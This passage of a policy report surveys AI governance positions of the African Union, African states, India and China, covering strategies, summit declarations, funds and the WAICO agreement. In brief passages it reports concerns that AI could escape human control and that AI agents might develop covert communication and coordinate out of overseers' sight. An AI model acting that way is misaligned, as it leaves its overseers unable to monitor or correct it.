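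The next opportunity to change this comes in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs must consult governments on the common understandings. The Assembly will review the Compact in the session that opens that September, and can then also decide whether and on what terms both bodies continue. Governments could use the review to add a duty to report serious incidents, or a way for countries to challenge a sudden loss of access. They would first need to agree on this among themselves, and the G77 asked for neither in its Geneva statement.

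## What African states ask for

The Group of 77 speaks for so many governments that most of its requests are general. African governments have set out theirs in more detail, mainly in the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the 55-member African Union (AU). AU ministers adopted it in Accra in July 2024, two months before the Global Digital Compact. African ministers had asked for work on a common position on AI as early as 2019, before ChatGPT and the AI summits.

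### The Continental AI Strategy

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and is mainly a plan for using AI. Its top three sectors are agriculture, health and education, and climate adaptation is another priority. Under its "local first" principle, AI in Africa should above all address African problems such as food security and health care. Very little of the text is about building frontier models.

The AU's economic case for AI rests on weak estimates. It cites a PwC estimate that AI could be worth up to $1.5 trillion to Africa, which it equates with 6% of the continent's GDP. Elsewhere it puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion 44%. A second estimate simply assumes that Africa will capture 5% of the worldwide gains McKinsey expects from generative AI, which gives $110 billion to $220 billion a year, or roughly 3% to 6.5% of GDP. The AU concedes that evidence on AI's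 impact in Africa is lacking.

The African Union's list of the main AI risks begins with environmental harm, including data centres' use of fresh water for cooling. It also includes biased systems, loss of privacy, lost jobs, wider gaps between men and women, disinformation, foreign influence through imported technology, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The list counts lack of access to AI, which it calls "the AI divide", as a risk too, so for the AU a policy that slows the spread of AI also increases a safety risk.

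The main list does not include loss of human control over AI. A later section on safety describes three kinds of threat from generative AI: digital attacks and fraud, damage to political systems, and physical danger as AI is built into infrastructure and weapons. The AU took these from a British government paper on frontier AI, so the Bletchley agenda somewhat influenced the AU's text, even though the AU complains there that Africa is absent from such discussions.

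Two recommendations address frontier risk more directly. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, is to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU also wants an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Taken literally, this is a form of prior approval, stricter than anything governments signed at the Bletchley or Seoul summits. But the board could act only on groups that applied to it, and the leading laboratories train their models outside Africa.

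The AU's complaint about global rules is largely practical. Rich countries host most of the meetings, travel is expensive, and African officials often lack information about events or the training to follow technical discussions. The AU wants global governance to be "more cohesive, inclusive, balanced, equitable and accessible". This describes how governments should make the rules but doesn't specify what the rules should require of companies such as OpenAI.

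The African Union's AI strategy says African governments and businesses should mainly fund AI development, because the AU wants "sovereign AI capabilities". However, it describes the African private sector's current contribution as insignificant and also seeks money from foreign governments, development funds and philanthropists. It plans a financing strategy, a regional fund and two fundraising forums by 2030 but gives no total cost, so it is unclear how much of the plan African budgets could cover.

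### From data to a seat

The AU's demands build on one another, beginning with data. Tools that process speech or text in an African language need examples of that language, and too few exist. A handful of companies have access to most of the data on Africans. The AU therefore wants governments to open up public datasets and pool them across borders, under rules that protect personal information. It also worries that models built mainly on English carry the worldviews of rich countries.

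Africa has few data centres to store and process the data. In 2023 it had 1.8% of the world's 5,364 larger data centres, or about 97, and they met around a tenth of the continent's demand. Researchers can sometimes use computers abroad, but poor connections and problems with data rules make this difficult. Building more data centres at home requires reliable electricity, which most African countries don't have, so when African states ask for compute, they are partly asking for power stations.

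The centres also need skilled staff, and the AU wants training at every level, from primary school to the civil service. Trained people are hard to keep, however. The AU lists the prominence of African experts at international AI meetings as a brain drain, presumably because many of them work for foreign institutions.

The last demand is for a seat in the forums where governments and experts set standards. The AU wants to train diplomats, agree on common African positions before major meetings, host more of those meetings, and use its G20 membership.

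This order makes sense for building an AI industry, but it is a slow way to gain influence. The AU's timetable sets aside 2025 and 2026 for policies, fundraising and preparation, followed by a review in 2027 and the start of the core projects in 2028. By then, governments elsewhere will have settled much of AI governance. A diplomat who wants a rule against AI scams on mobile-money platforms doesn't need a national supercomputer first, so African states could reasonably demand a seat before they demand compute.

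### The Kigali declaration and its fund

Ministers and officials made many of the same demands at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said in his opening speech, "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player" (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*).

The text, as reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments on digital policy. Of the UN's African members, only Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had broken off relations with Rwanda that January, are missing. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* counts 49 states, so the number of signatories is uncertain.

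The signatories promise shared African datasets and open models, "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region, stronger doctoral programmes, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They endorse an African scientific panel to study AI's risks and benefits, and an Africa AI Council to shape the continent's position in the global AI economy. The declaration contains no demands on frontier developers. The signatories acknowledge the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, although most of them had no part in the first two.

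The technology company Qhala unveiled the declaration, a statement of African sovereignty, with outside support from the Gates Foundation, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025). The Star also reports that leaders endorsed the Council only "in principle".

The declaration's largest promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. That is about 1.8% of the continent's GDP, and twenty times the upper figure for the global fund that the UN Secretary-General proposed three months later. The clause names no contributors and sets no deadline. There seems to be no public account of money paid in or spent. Brookings notes that there was little transparency about what happened to the funding that accompanied earlier AI declarations,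 including Bletchley's.

In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" from launch to delivery, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* (Whitehead, 2026). *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front of the AI Race* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a $10 billion technology fund as the anchor of a $50 billion effort. This was a personal proposal, not AU policy.

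National plans are smaller but have government backing. Morocco intends to create a 2.5 billion dirham (about $256 million) fund for start-ups, according to Whitehead's *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (2026). Reaching $60 billion would take more than 230 funds of that size.

African states have made the most progress on the demands that cost the least. In 2024 the AU counted six members with a national strategy devoted to AI alone. By mid-2026 at least nine more had published a strategy or a looser policy framework. The demand for a seat in international AI governance is partly met, since every African government can attend the UN's Global Dialogue and Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes. Foreign governments, China above all, offer training. Compute needs the most money, and progress there consists mostly of announcements.

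### AU decisions in 2026

AI does not seem to have been a priority at the AU's annual summit in February 2026, whose theme was water and sanitation. The Institute for Security Studies' *AU Summit 2026* groups the summit's decisions under six headings, from peace and security to historical justice, and AI is not one of them.

Two months later, on 16 April, the AU's Peace and Security Council met at ministerial level and adopted its *Communiqué* (2026) on AI governance, peace and security. The Council can speak for the AU on conflict, but it has no power over AI companies, and its communiqué carries less weight than a position negotiated by all 55 AU member states.

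Dersso and Habu (2026), researchers at Amani Africa, a think tank that follows the Council, see a change in African attitudes to AI. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, they write that Africa first greeted AI with enthusiasm, but that the technology has developed faster than national or international safeguards. This is their interpretation, and the AU's 2024 strategy was already more cautious than the word "optimism" suggests.

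### Three speeches in the Security Council

Statements by individual governments help check whether the AU's texts reflect what its members want. Algeria, Sierra Leone and Somalia, then the African members of the UN Security Council, spoke in its debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Algeria's foreign minister came closest to the AU's account of what Africa lacks. He said that 38% of Africans were online, compared with 68% of people worldwide, and that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. His priorities were investment in infrastructure, skills and regulation. He also said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones.

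Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" and dependence on foreign technology, and asked for support for African plans that put control of data first. Sierra Leone's foreign minister endorsed the AU strategy. He called the subject "visceral" for Africans because earlier inventions, such as ships and gunpowder, had brought them slavery and slaughter.

All three therefore agreed with the AU on access, data and skills, but they were more definite about international rules. Somalia wanted global standards and ways to hold those who misuse AI accountable. Sierra Leone wanted a ban on using generative AI against civilians, and a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding "such immense power over the rest of the world". Algeria suggested that the UN convention against cybercrime, whose negotiation it had led, could help states assert sovereignty over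 their data. Human rights groups have criticised that convention for the surveillance powers it gives governments, and the AU lists unlawful surveillance among the risks of AI.

The setting probably explains some of this, because speakers in the Security Council are expected to talk about threats. The same ministers might speak differently at an investment conference. The Stimson Center reports that Kenya used the debate to point to AI's promise for health systems and the response to climate change.

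In their speeches, Algeria, Sierra Leone and Somalia did not ask for a limit on how capable a model may become, although Yoshua Bengio had just told the Council that AI might surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years and could escape human control. Algeria and Sierra Leone spoke of human control only over weapons and the use of force. Somalia's president did not mention human control, and named autonomous weapons only as one of several misuses of AI. Sierra Leone did address the designers of the most advanced models, but asked them to watch for bias and discrimination.

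### The charge that African governments neglect safety

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, argue that African governments pay far more attention to AI's opportunities than to its dangers. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the AU, along with strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. They rated each government's documents for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and also rated the strategies for institutional detail.

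They distinguish between "proximate" and "structural" risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks may grow as AI becomes more capable, and include the concentration of power, weaker democratic control and systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

Every strategy received the top rating for development. Safety ratings varied much more. Nine countries and the AU appear in both sets of documents:

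| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

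Four governments scored lower in their leaders' speeches than in their written strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. The gap is widest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Specialists often help to write strategies, while leaders may aim their speeches at investors and voters, so the speeches could be a better guide to what a government will spend money on.

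Iluobe and Selvan found that governments concentrated on proximate risks and paid little attention to structural ones. They think this matters because changing course is expensive once a country has built its services on a foreign company's infrastructure and adopted standards written elsewhere. A government that delays may find that others have already chosen its infrastructure and standards. Dependence on foreign technology can also leave a country relying on foreign judgements of what is safe. Iluobe and Selvan cite Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed abroad do not transfer reliably to African conditions, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ.

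A government short of clinics, teachers and electricity has good reason to put its limited money and staff into those first, and to leave uncertain or distant dangers until the country is richer. Iluobe and Selvan describe this as treating safety as a luxury good, and answer that many of the dangers are already here. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. The researchers add that technology companies influence what governments treat as a priority, so the companies are partly responsible for the apparent choice between safety and growth.

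The first answer is persuasive for disinformation and surveillance, but less so for the danger that AI escapes human control, which a poor country can do little about alone. The point about companies is plausible, but it does not show that any particular African government dropped a safety measure under the companies' influence.

The charge of neglect seems too broad given the study's own ratings, in which seven of the thirteen countries' strategies scored at least medium on safety, including two that scored high. Iluobe and Selvan do not rate strategies from other continents in the same way, and they acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. The ratings also rely on only about three public statements per government, so adding or removing one speech could change a rating.

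The distinction between proximate and structural risk is a bigger problem. The study classifies Kenya's concerns about "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as proximate, although dependence on foreign technology and concentrated power are structural by its own definition. Somalia and Sierra Leone, which are not in the sample, raised the same two subjects in the Security Council. African governments do seem to worry about structural risk, at least when it means a few foreign states and companies having too much power.

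The charge is much stronger when it concerns loss of control or institutions. Both the AU's texts and the three speeches offer little on loss of control. On institutions, the AU planned to create an advisory board on AI and designate centres of excellence, including for safety research, by the end of 2026. A centre that tested existing models in African languages would cost far less than the data centres in the Kigali declaration. It would also give African officials evidence that the large laboratories often lack, and so a stronger case for helping to write the tests.

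## India's position since 2023

India has more to bargain with than most African states, including a very large market for AI and a technical workforce that American companies want. Since 2023 it has also presented itself as the voice of countries without those advantages, though no group of states appointed it to that role. Cuba, Uganda, Iraq and Uruguay have chaired the Group of 77 in these years. India's claim rests mostly on the meetings it has hosted and the topics it put on their agendas.

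### Two meetings in 2023

At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, G20 leaders promised "further discussions on international governance for AI" and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. India gave more attention to digital public infrastructure, the shared identity, payment and data systems on which governments can build services. It had built such systems for more than a billion people and could offer the model to other countries. It proposed an alliance to help low- and middle-income countries build and fund their own, but the leaders only took note of the proposal, which did not commit them to support it. The summit probably helped developing countries more by giving the African Union a seat in the G20, which India had pushed for.

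In December 2023, India hosted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which then had 29 members. Prime Minister Narendra Modi used the event to call for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, which he compared to existing international agreements and protocols (New India Abroad). He also warned that AI tools could fall into terrorists' hands (Business Standard, *PM Modi calls for global framework for ethical use of AI*, 2023). His most specific idea was an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities (PMIndia, the prime minister's official website). A few weeks earlier at Bletchley, India's junior IT minister had argued against letting innovation outpace regulation.

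Shortly before India began a year leading GPAI, the other members backed its plan for projects to widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms and test facilities in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). They also made sustainable agriculture a priority and promised to look for new members among poorer countries. In 2024, again in New Delhi, they joined GPAI to the OECD, with members of both taking part "on equal footing", according to GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024). This gave India an equal place in a forum attached to an organisation of mostly rich countries, but it did not help Malawi, which belonged to neither GPAI nor the OECD.

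India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where Modi called for "collective global efforts" on AI. The Permanent Mission of India in Geneva repeated the phrase in its *Statement by India at the 3rd UNAOC Dialogue on AI* (2025). India was also preparing its own rules, which turned out much lighter than Modi's 2023 speech had suggested.

### "Innovation over Restraint"

The Government of India published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. A committee that the IT ministry had appointed in July wrote them, adapting seven principles from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. The third, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all other things being equal", which read literally makes it only a tie-breaker. The recommendations go further. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage and wanted India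 to use existing laws to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Most of the new measures are voluntary. Companies would publish transparency reports, certify themselves and report incidents to a national database without fear of penalties. In return, the state could offer them official endorsements or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal protection. Amal Mohanty, a lead author, told DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the EU's AI Act. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured.

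India also wants to build legal requirements into software, which it calls a techno-legal approach. In its data-sharing system, for example, an electronic token records a person's permission, and data is not shared without one. A poor country could adopt such a system without first hiring hundreds of inspectors, so the idea has some appeal as an export. It works best for consent, labelling and record-keeping, but whoever designs the system also makes many of the rules.

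Unlike the African Union's main list of AI risks, India's includes loss of control. The committee worried that AI agents might develop covert ways of communicating and coordinate their actions. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too quickly for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading. These safeguards apply to systems already in use. For risk in general, the committee wanted an Indian framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". That makes sense for deepfakes, which have already harmed many people, but a government that waits for evidence that a model can escape control may get it too late. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending foresight exercises and, in the long term, new laws for emerging capabilities.

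The domestic programme mainly aims to build AI capacity. By August 2025, the state-run IndiaAI Mission was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. The target is 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). xAI already had roughly that many in Memphis alone. The government was also covering up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian foundation models, and would receive shares in exchange for 60% of that support.

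A Government of India committee suggested that India's approach could benefit the Global South and told the government to deliver tangible outcomes when it hosted the next AI summit.

### The summit in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 and lasted most of a week. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Bletchley had been a closed meeting about risk, while India opened its summit to the public and organised it around "people, planet and progress". Sessions covered farming, health care and finance, and the official slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, said approvingly that no credible Western summit would have used that slogan.

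More than 100 countries sent delegations to the summit, and over 20 heads of state attended. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a government account, puts attendance at about 600,000, twice the figure in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because organisers had restricted entry at short notice. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, with a smaller delegation than in Paris. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the Chinese New Year was one reason. Chen repeated China's support for global governance but did not mention its planned organisation, WAICO.

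Nearly everyone wanted "sovereignty" in AI, but they meant different things by it. IAPS found that India meant the ability to build AI at home, while France meant independence from a few powerful companies. For the United States, it meant owning and using the best technology, preferably American. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that American companies could build AI infrastructure in their countries: "They build it; it's yours." That promise looked weaker after the US order to Anthropic in June.

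### What the signatories agreed to

India announced 88 endorsements of the AI Impact Summit declaration. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and IFAD, the UN's fund for rural development. According to the South Centre, 92 countries had endorsed it by March.

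Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* puts the "Global South" share of the signatories at 75% and the "Global North" share at 35%, which cannot both be right because they total 110%. Of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, 38 (44%) belong to the Group of 77, compared with 39% at Bletchley and 28% in Paris. Judging by membership lists, 28 of the 87 were among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body had found outside all of the seven initiatives it examined, including Bangladesh, Bolivia and Ethiopia. Adding New Delhi to those initiatives would reduce the number left out to 90. But only twelve African states are on the list, and they do not include Nigeria or South Africa.

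The declaration has seven themes, each with at least one new project:

| Theme | Project | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| AI resources | Charter on wider access to computing power and other basics | Take note |
| Economic growth | Collection of successful AI uses for others to copy | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Library of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise its development |
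| Science | Network of research institutions | Take note |
| Social empowerment | Platform for sharing experience | Take note |
| Skills | Principles for retraining and a workforce guide | Take note |
| Energy and resilience | Guiding principles and an infrastructure guide | Recognise the principles, take note of the guide |

The declaration does not require any signatory to spend money, share chips or change a law, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The projects may still be useful, since a ministry in Nepal could save months by copying a farming tool that already works in India. But the declaration does not oblige anyone to provide Nepal with the computing power to run it.

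### What happened to frontier risk

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis said AGI could arrive within five years. The declaration does not mention frontier AI, and it omits Bletchley's warnings about catastrophic harm and Seoul's plans for risk thresholds. On safety, the signatories agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the value of voluntary industry-led measures.

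The companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to improve testing across languages and cultures and, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. In Seoul, developers had promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat, though it adds that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

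The promise on languages is more relevant to safety than IAPS acknowledges, because testing in Hindi or Swahili can reveal unsafe answers that testing in English misses. India had a good opportunity to link its agenda to Bletchley's, for example by asking developers to test for dangerous capabilities in more languages, but the commitments do not include this. The companies are to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process.

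India probably kept the text weak partly to get American support. The New Delhi declaration omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that had reportedly put the United States off in Paris, even though the summit promised welfare for all. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed this time, alongside China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Kratsios had said the same week, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings reads the US signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, but the United States may equally have signed because it saw nothing in the text to object to.

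### How others judged it

The South Centre gave the warmest assessment, which is not surprising because it is an organisation of developing countries, including India. It said the summit showed how the needs of developing countries can be central to the global agenda, and that the declaration set out priorities governments could develop further at the UN. But it also called the declaration aspirational and wanted the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue to follow it up.

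Research ICT Africa, a policy research centre, also welcomed the wider participation and the emphasis on development, but found the commitments "minimal and operationally thin", with no answer to how poorer countries would pay for infrastructure and computing power. It pointed out that earlier summits had led to safety institutes and, in Paris, a coalition on AI's environmental effects, whereas the New Delhi summit produced no new coalition of middle powers.

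The strongest criticism came from Brazil. James Görgen, a public policy specialist, argued in CircleID's *AI* that India had wasted the best chance so far to organise developing countries. He wanted technology transfer, limits on the market power of large companies, and payment for the data they take from poorer countries. The declaration includes none of these and does not mention developing countries or the UN. According to Görgen, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was reluctant to sign because the text did not mention the UN, and Brazil agreed only at the last minute.

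Görgen overstates the document's effect when he writes that it strips the UN of central responsibility for AI governance. The text is non-binding and does not mention the Global Dialogue, whose terms the General Assembly had already set, so it cannot take anything away from the Dialogue. His criticism that the document was a missed opportunity is stronger, though an ambitious text would almost certainly have lost US support. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development happens in so few countries that the others have little leverage to force a negotiation. India could perhaps have assembled 60 developing countries behind a list of demands, but the companies and governments asked to meet those demands could still have ignored them.

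India's financial gains from the summit are harder to defend. India announced more than $250 billion in investment pledges for infrastructure, mainly at home. At the same summit, António Guterres asked for $3 billion for his proposed global fund, about 1% of that sum. India could not have redirected the investors' money to Malawi, because investors choose projects they expect to be profitable, but India was still the clearest financial winner from a summit about sharing AI's benefits.

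### Speaking for others and bargaining for itself

On 20 February, during the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry, who signed for India, had complained three months earlier in his foreword to the guidelines that only a few global players held the world's computing power, data and models. India and the United States signed a separate AI partnership that day, with the heads of Google and OpenAI present. Fortune described Pax Silica as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. Görgen called the Pax Silica signing the "real business" of the week and thought it aligned the largest democracy in the "Global South" with Washington.

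India remained in BRICS after joining and hosted the BRICS summit that September, so it had not completely changed sides. Refusing to join would not have given Kenya more chips, and India had a practical reason to join. It wants 100,000 advanced chips but cannot make them, and American export rules cover most of those on sale.

India's interests now differ from those of the countries it speaks for. If American officials help members buy chips, as Görgen says the State Department has promised, a country gains from being a member while others are not. When Krishnan asked Washington in June not to cut off American models abruptly, the assurances he reported were for India and other "trusted partners". He could have asked for a notice period that covered every country, which would have helped those with less influence without disadvantaging India, but nothing in his reported remarks suggests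 that he did.

India's preference for voluntary rules creates a similar problem. Light rules suit its software industry and made it easier for rival powers to sign one declaration. But the complaints India raises for developing countries are about companies that withhold models and governments that restrict chips. A voluntary charter on access to AI could not have kept Fable 5 running in Mumbai. India has shown little sign of wanting binding obligations, such as the mandatory technology transfer that the South Centre requested.

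India may also fear binding rules because others would probably write them. At a UN session on military AI in June 2026, its representative said that governance must not entrench existing technological divides or stigmatise the technology, according to NDTV. He wanted any future rules to ensure "equitable access", particularly for developing countries. On autonomous weapons, he asked for discussions that reflect "operational realities". This wording keeps India's options open as a military power. Sierra Leone, by contrast, requested a ban on using generative AI against civilians.

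### What India told the Global Dialogue

Speaking for India in Geneva on 7 July 2026, junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as foundations for AI governance. He also said that "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before the "Global South" can participate meaningfully, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. The African Union's strategy takes a similarly gradual approach, with capacity first.

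Singh was much clearer about where governments should negotiate. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said the Dialogue had to take place at the UN, although India's own summit declaration had left the UN out. He also called the Dialogue "not merely a forum" but "a deciding forum", though its terms of reference do not allow it to decide anything. He may have been expressing a hope, but he does not seem to have proposed any new powers for it. Neither The Tribune nor IANS reports any mention of frontier models or the June cut-off.

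Much of this matches India's position in 2023, when it also wanted wider access, human control and international cooperation, and that year's G20 text had already called for a pro-innovation approach. But Modi had made his appeal to GPAI's few members, while Singh addressed most of the world's governments and wanted the main discussion to stay at the UN.

India's requests had become less specific, however. In 2023 Modi wanted a framework comparable to existing international agreements and proposed sorting AI tools by capability. At India's 2026 summit, he asked for a trusted data framework, transparent "glass box" safety rules, and human values in AI, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The traffic-light audit does not seem to appear in the guidelines or the Geneva speech. Hassabis's plan for an American standards body,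 published a week after Singh spoke, does sort models by capability.

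## China's offer to lead capacity building

India's minister told the Geneva meeting that capacity gaps had to close before poorer countries could take part properly. China has been offering to help close them since 2023. Unlike India, it has companies that build near-frontier models and publish the weights of many of them, so it has models to share. The offer began as a short statement of principles, and by November 2026 it included an international organisation with 38 signatories.

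### From principles to a plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. The initiative calls for AI governance under the UN, a larger say for developing countries, and testing graded by level of risk. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of monopolies and sanctions to disrupt supply chains. These objections were fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on chip sales to China the day before.

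According to another passage, AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. This could appeal both to governments that want foreign platforms to protect their citizens' data and to governments that want those platforms to censor their critics.

China then took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese draft. The United States also supported it, as China had supported an American draft on trustworthy AI that March. The resolution encourages help for poorer states with skills, data and infrastructure for civilian AI, but it doesn't specify an amount of funding or require anyone to provide it. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Chinese diplomats can cite against American controls on chip exports, though American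 diplomats can treat the phrase as harmless.

That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in New York and promised ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) counts eighty countries and UN bodies in the group. It also says the group introduced the July resolution, but the group first met five months after the General Assembly adopted it. The group holds seminars, and governments can join without committing money, so its size is better evidence of interest than of support for Chinese positions.

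Premier Li Qiang announced a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Basu, it covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and describes the UN as the "main channel" for governance. The Trump administration had published its own AI plan the same week. The diplomatic part of the American plan was mostly about countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so it offered little to developing countries looking for help.

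Li proposed WAICO at the same conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the body would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). The proposal did not win formal approval that year (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and in June 2026 officials were still preparing to set up the organization and inviting states to join (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

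### The WAICO agreement

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, reviews it article by article (Magliveras, 2026). Under Article 2, members aim to make AI available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the gap in access, and work together on risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, to improve cooperation on capacity building, and to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage open-source development, promote convergence with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations.

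The matching platform is the most practical of these functions. A farm ministry could describe the tool it needs, and a company or institute in another member state could offer one. Most offers would probably come from China, since no other known member has an AI industry of comparable size. None of the functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, block a dangerous model or order a member to keep supplying a model.

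A Council makes decisions by consensus where possible. Otherwise, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 votes are enough (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just under two-thirds). With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and the minimum is 18 votes. There seems to be no veto or weighting by size, so China formally has the same vote as Dominica. China's influence will come from hosting the organisation, probably paying for much of it, and owning most of the technology that the other members want.

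Magliveras worries that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would form a quorum, and he warns that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. This could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. But WAICO could still start work as little more than an arrangement between China and one or two friendly states. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, ratified the agreement on 6 November. According to Cao and Sun (2026), China was the first country to ratify it. WAICO then needed two more ratifications before it could legally exist.

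Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council can also consider a member's ability to pay. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims, and it may earn revenue from projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that aligns technical standards for its customers. The agreement leaves the size of the budget and the details of the scale to the Council.

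China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. This is somewhat at odds with China's description of the UN as the main channel. Two months before the signing, Basu expected China to build agreement inside WAICO and then coordinate members' positions at the UN. The Group of 77 and the EU do much the same, so the practice is not sinister in itself. Who writes the common position matters more. Magliveras calls WAICO "a project devised and so far executed by one state". If that is right, Okolo and Raji's complaint about governments signing texts that others have drafted applies to WAICO as well as to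 the G7.

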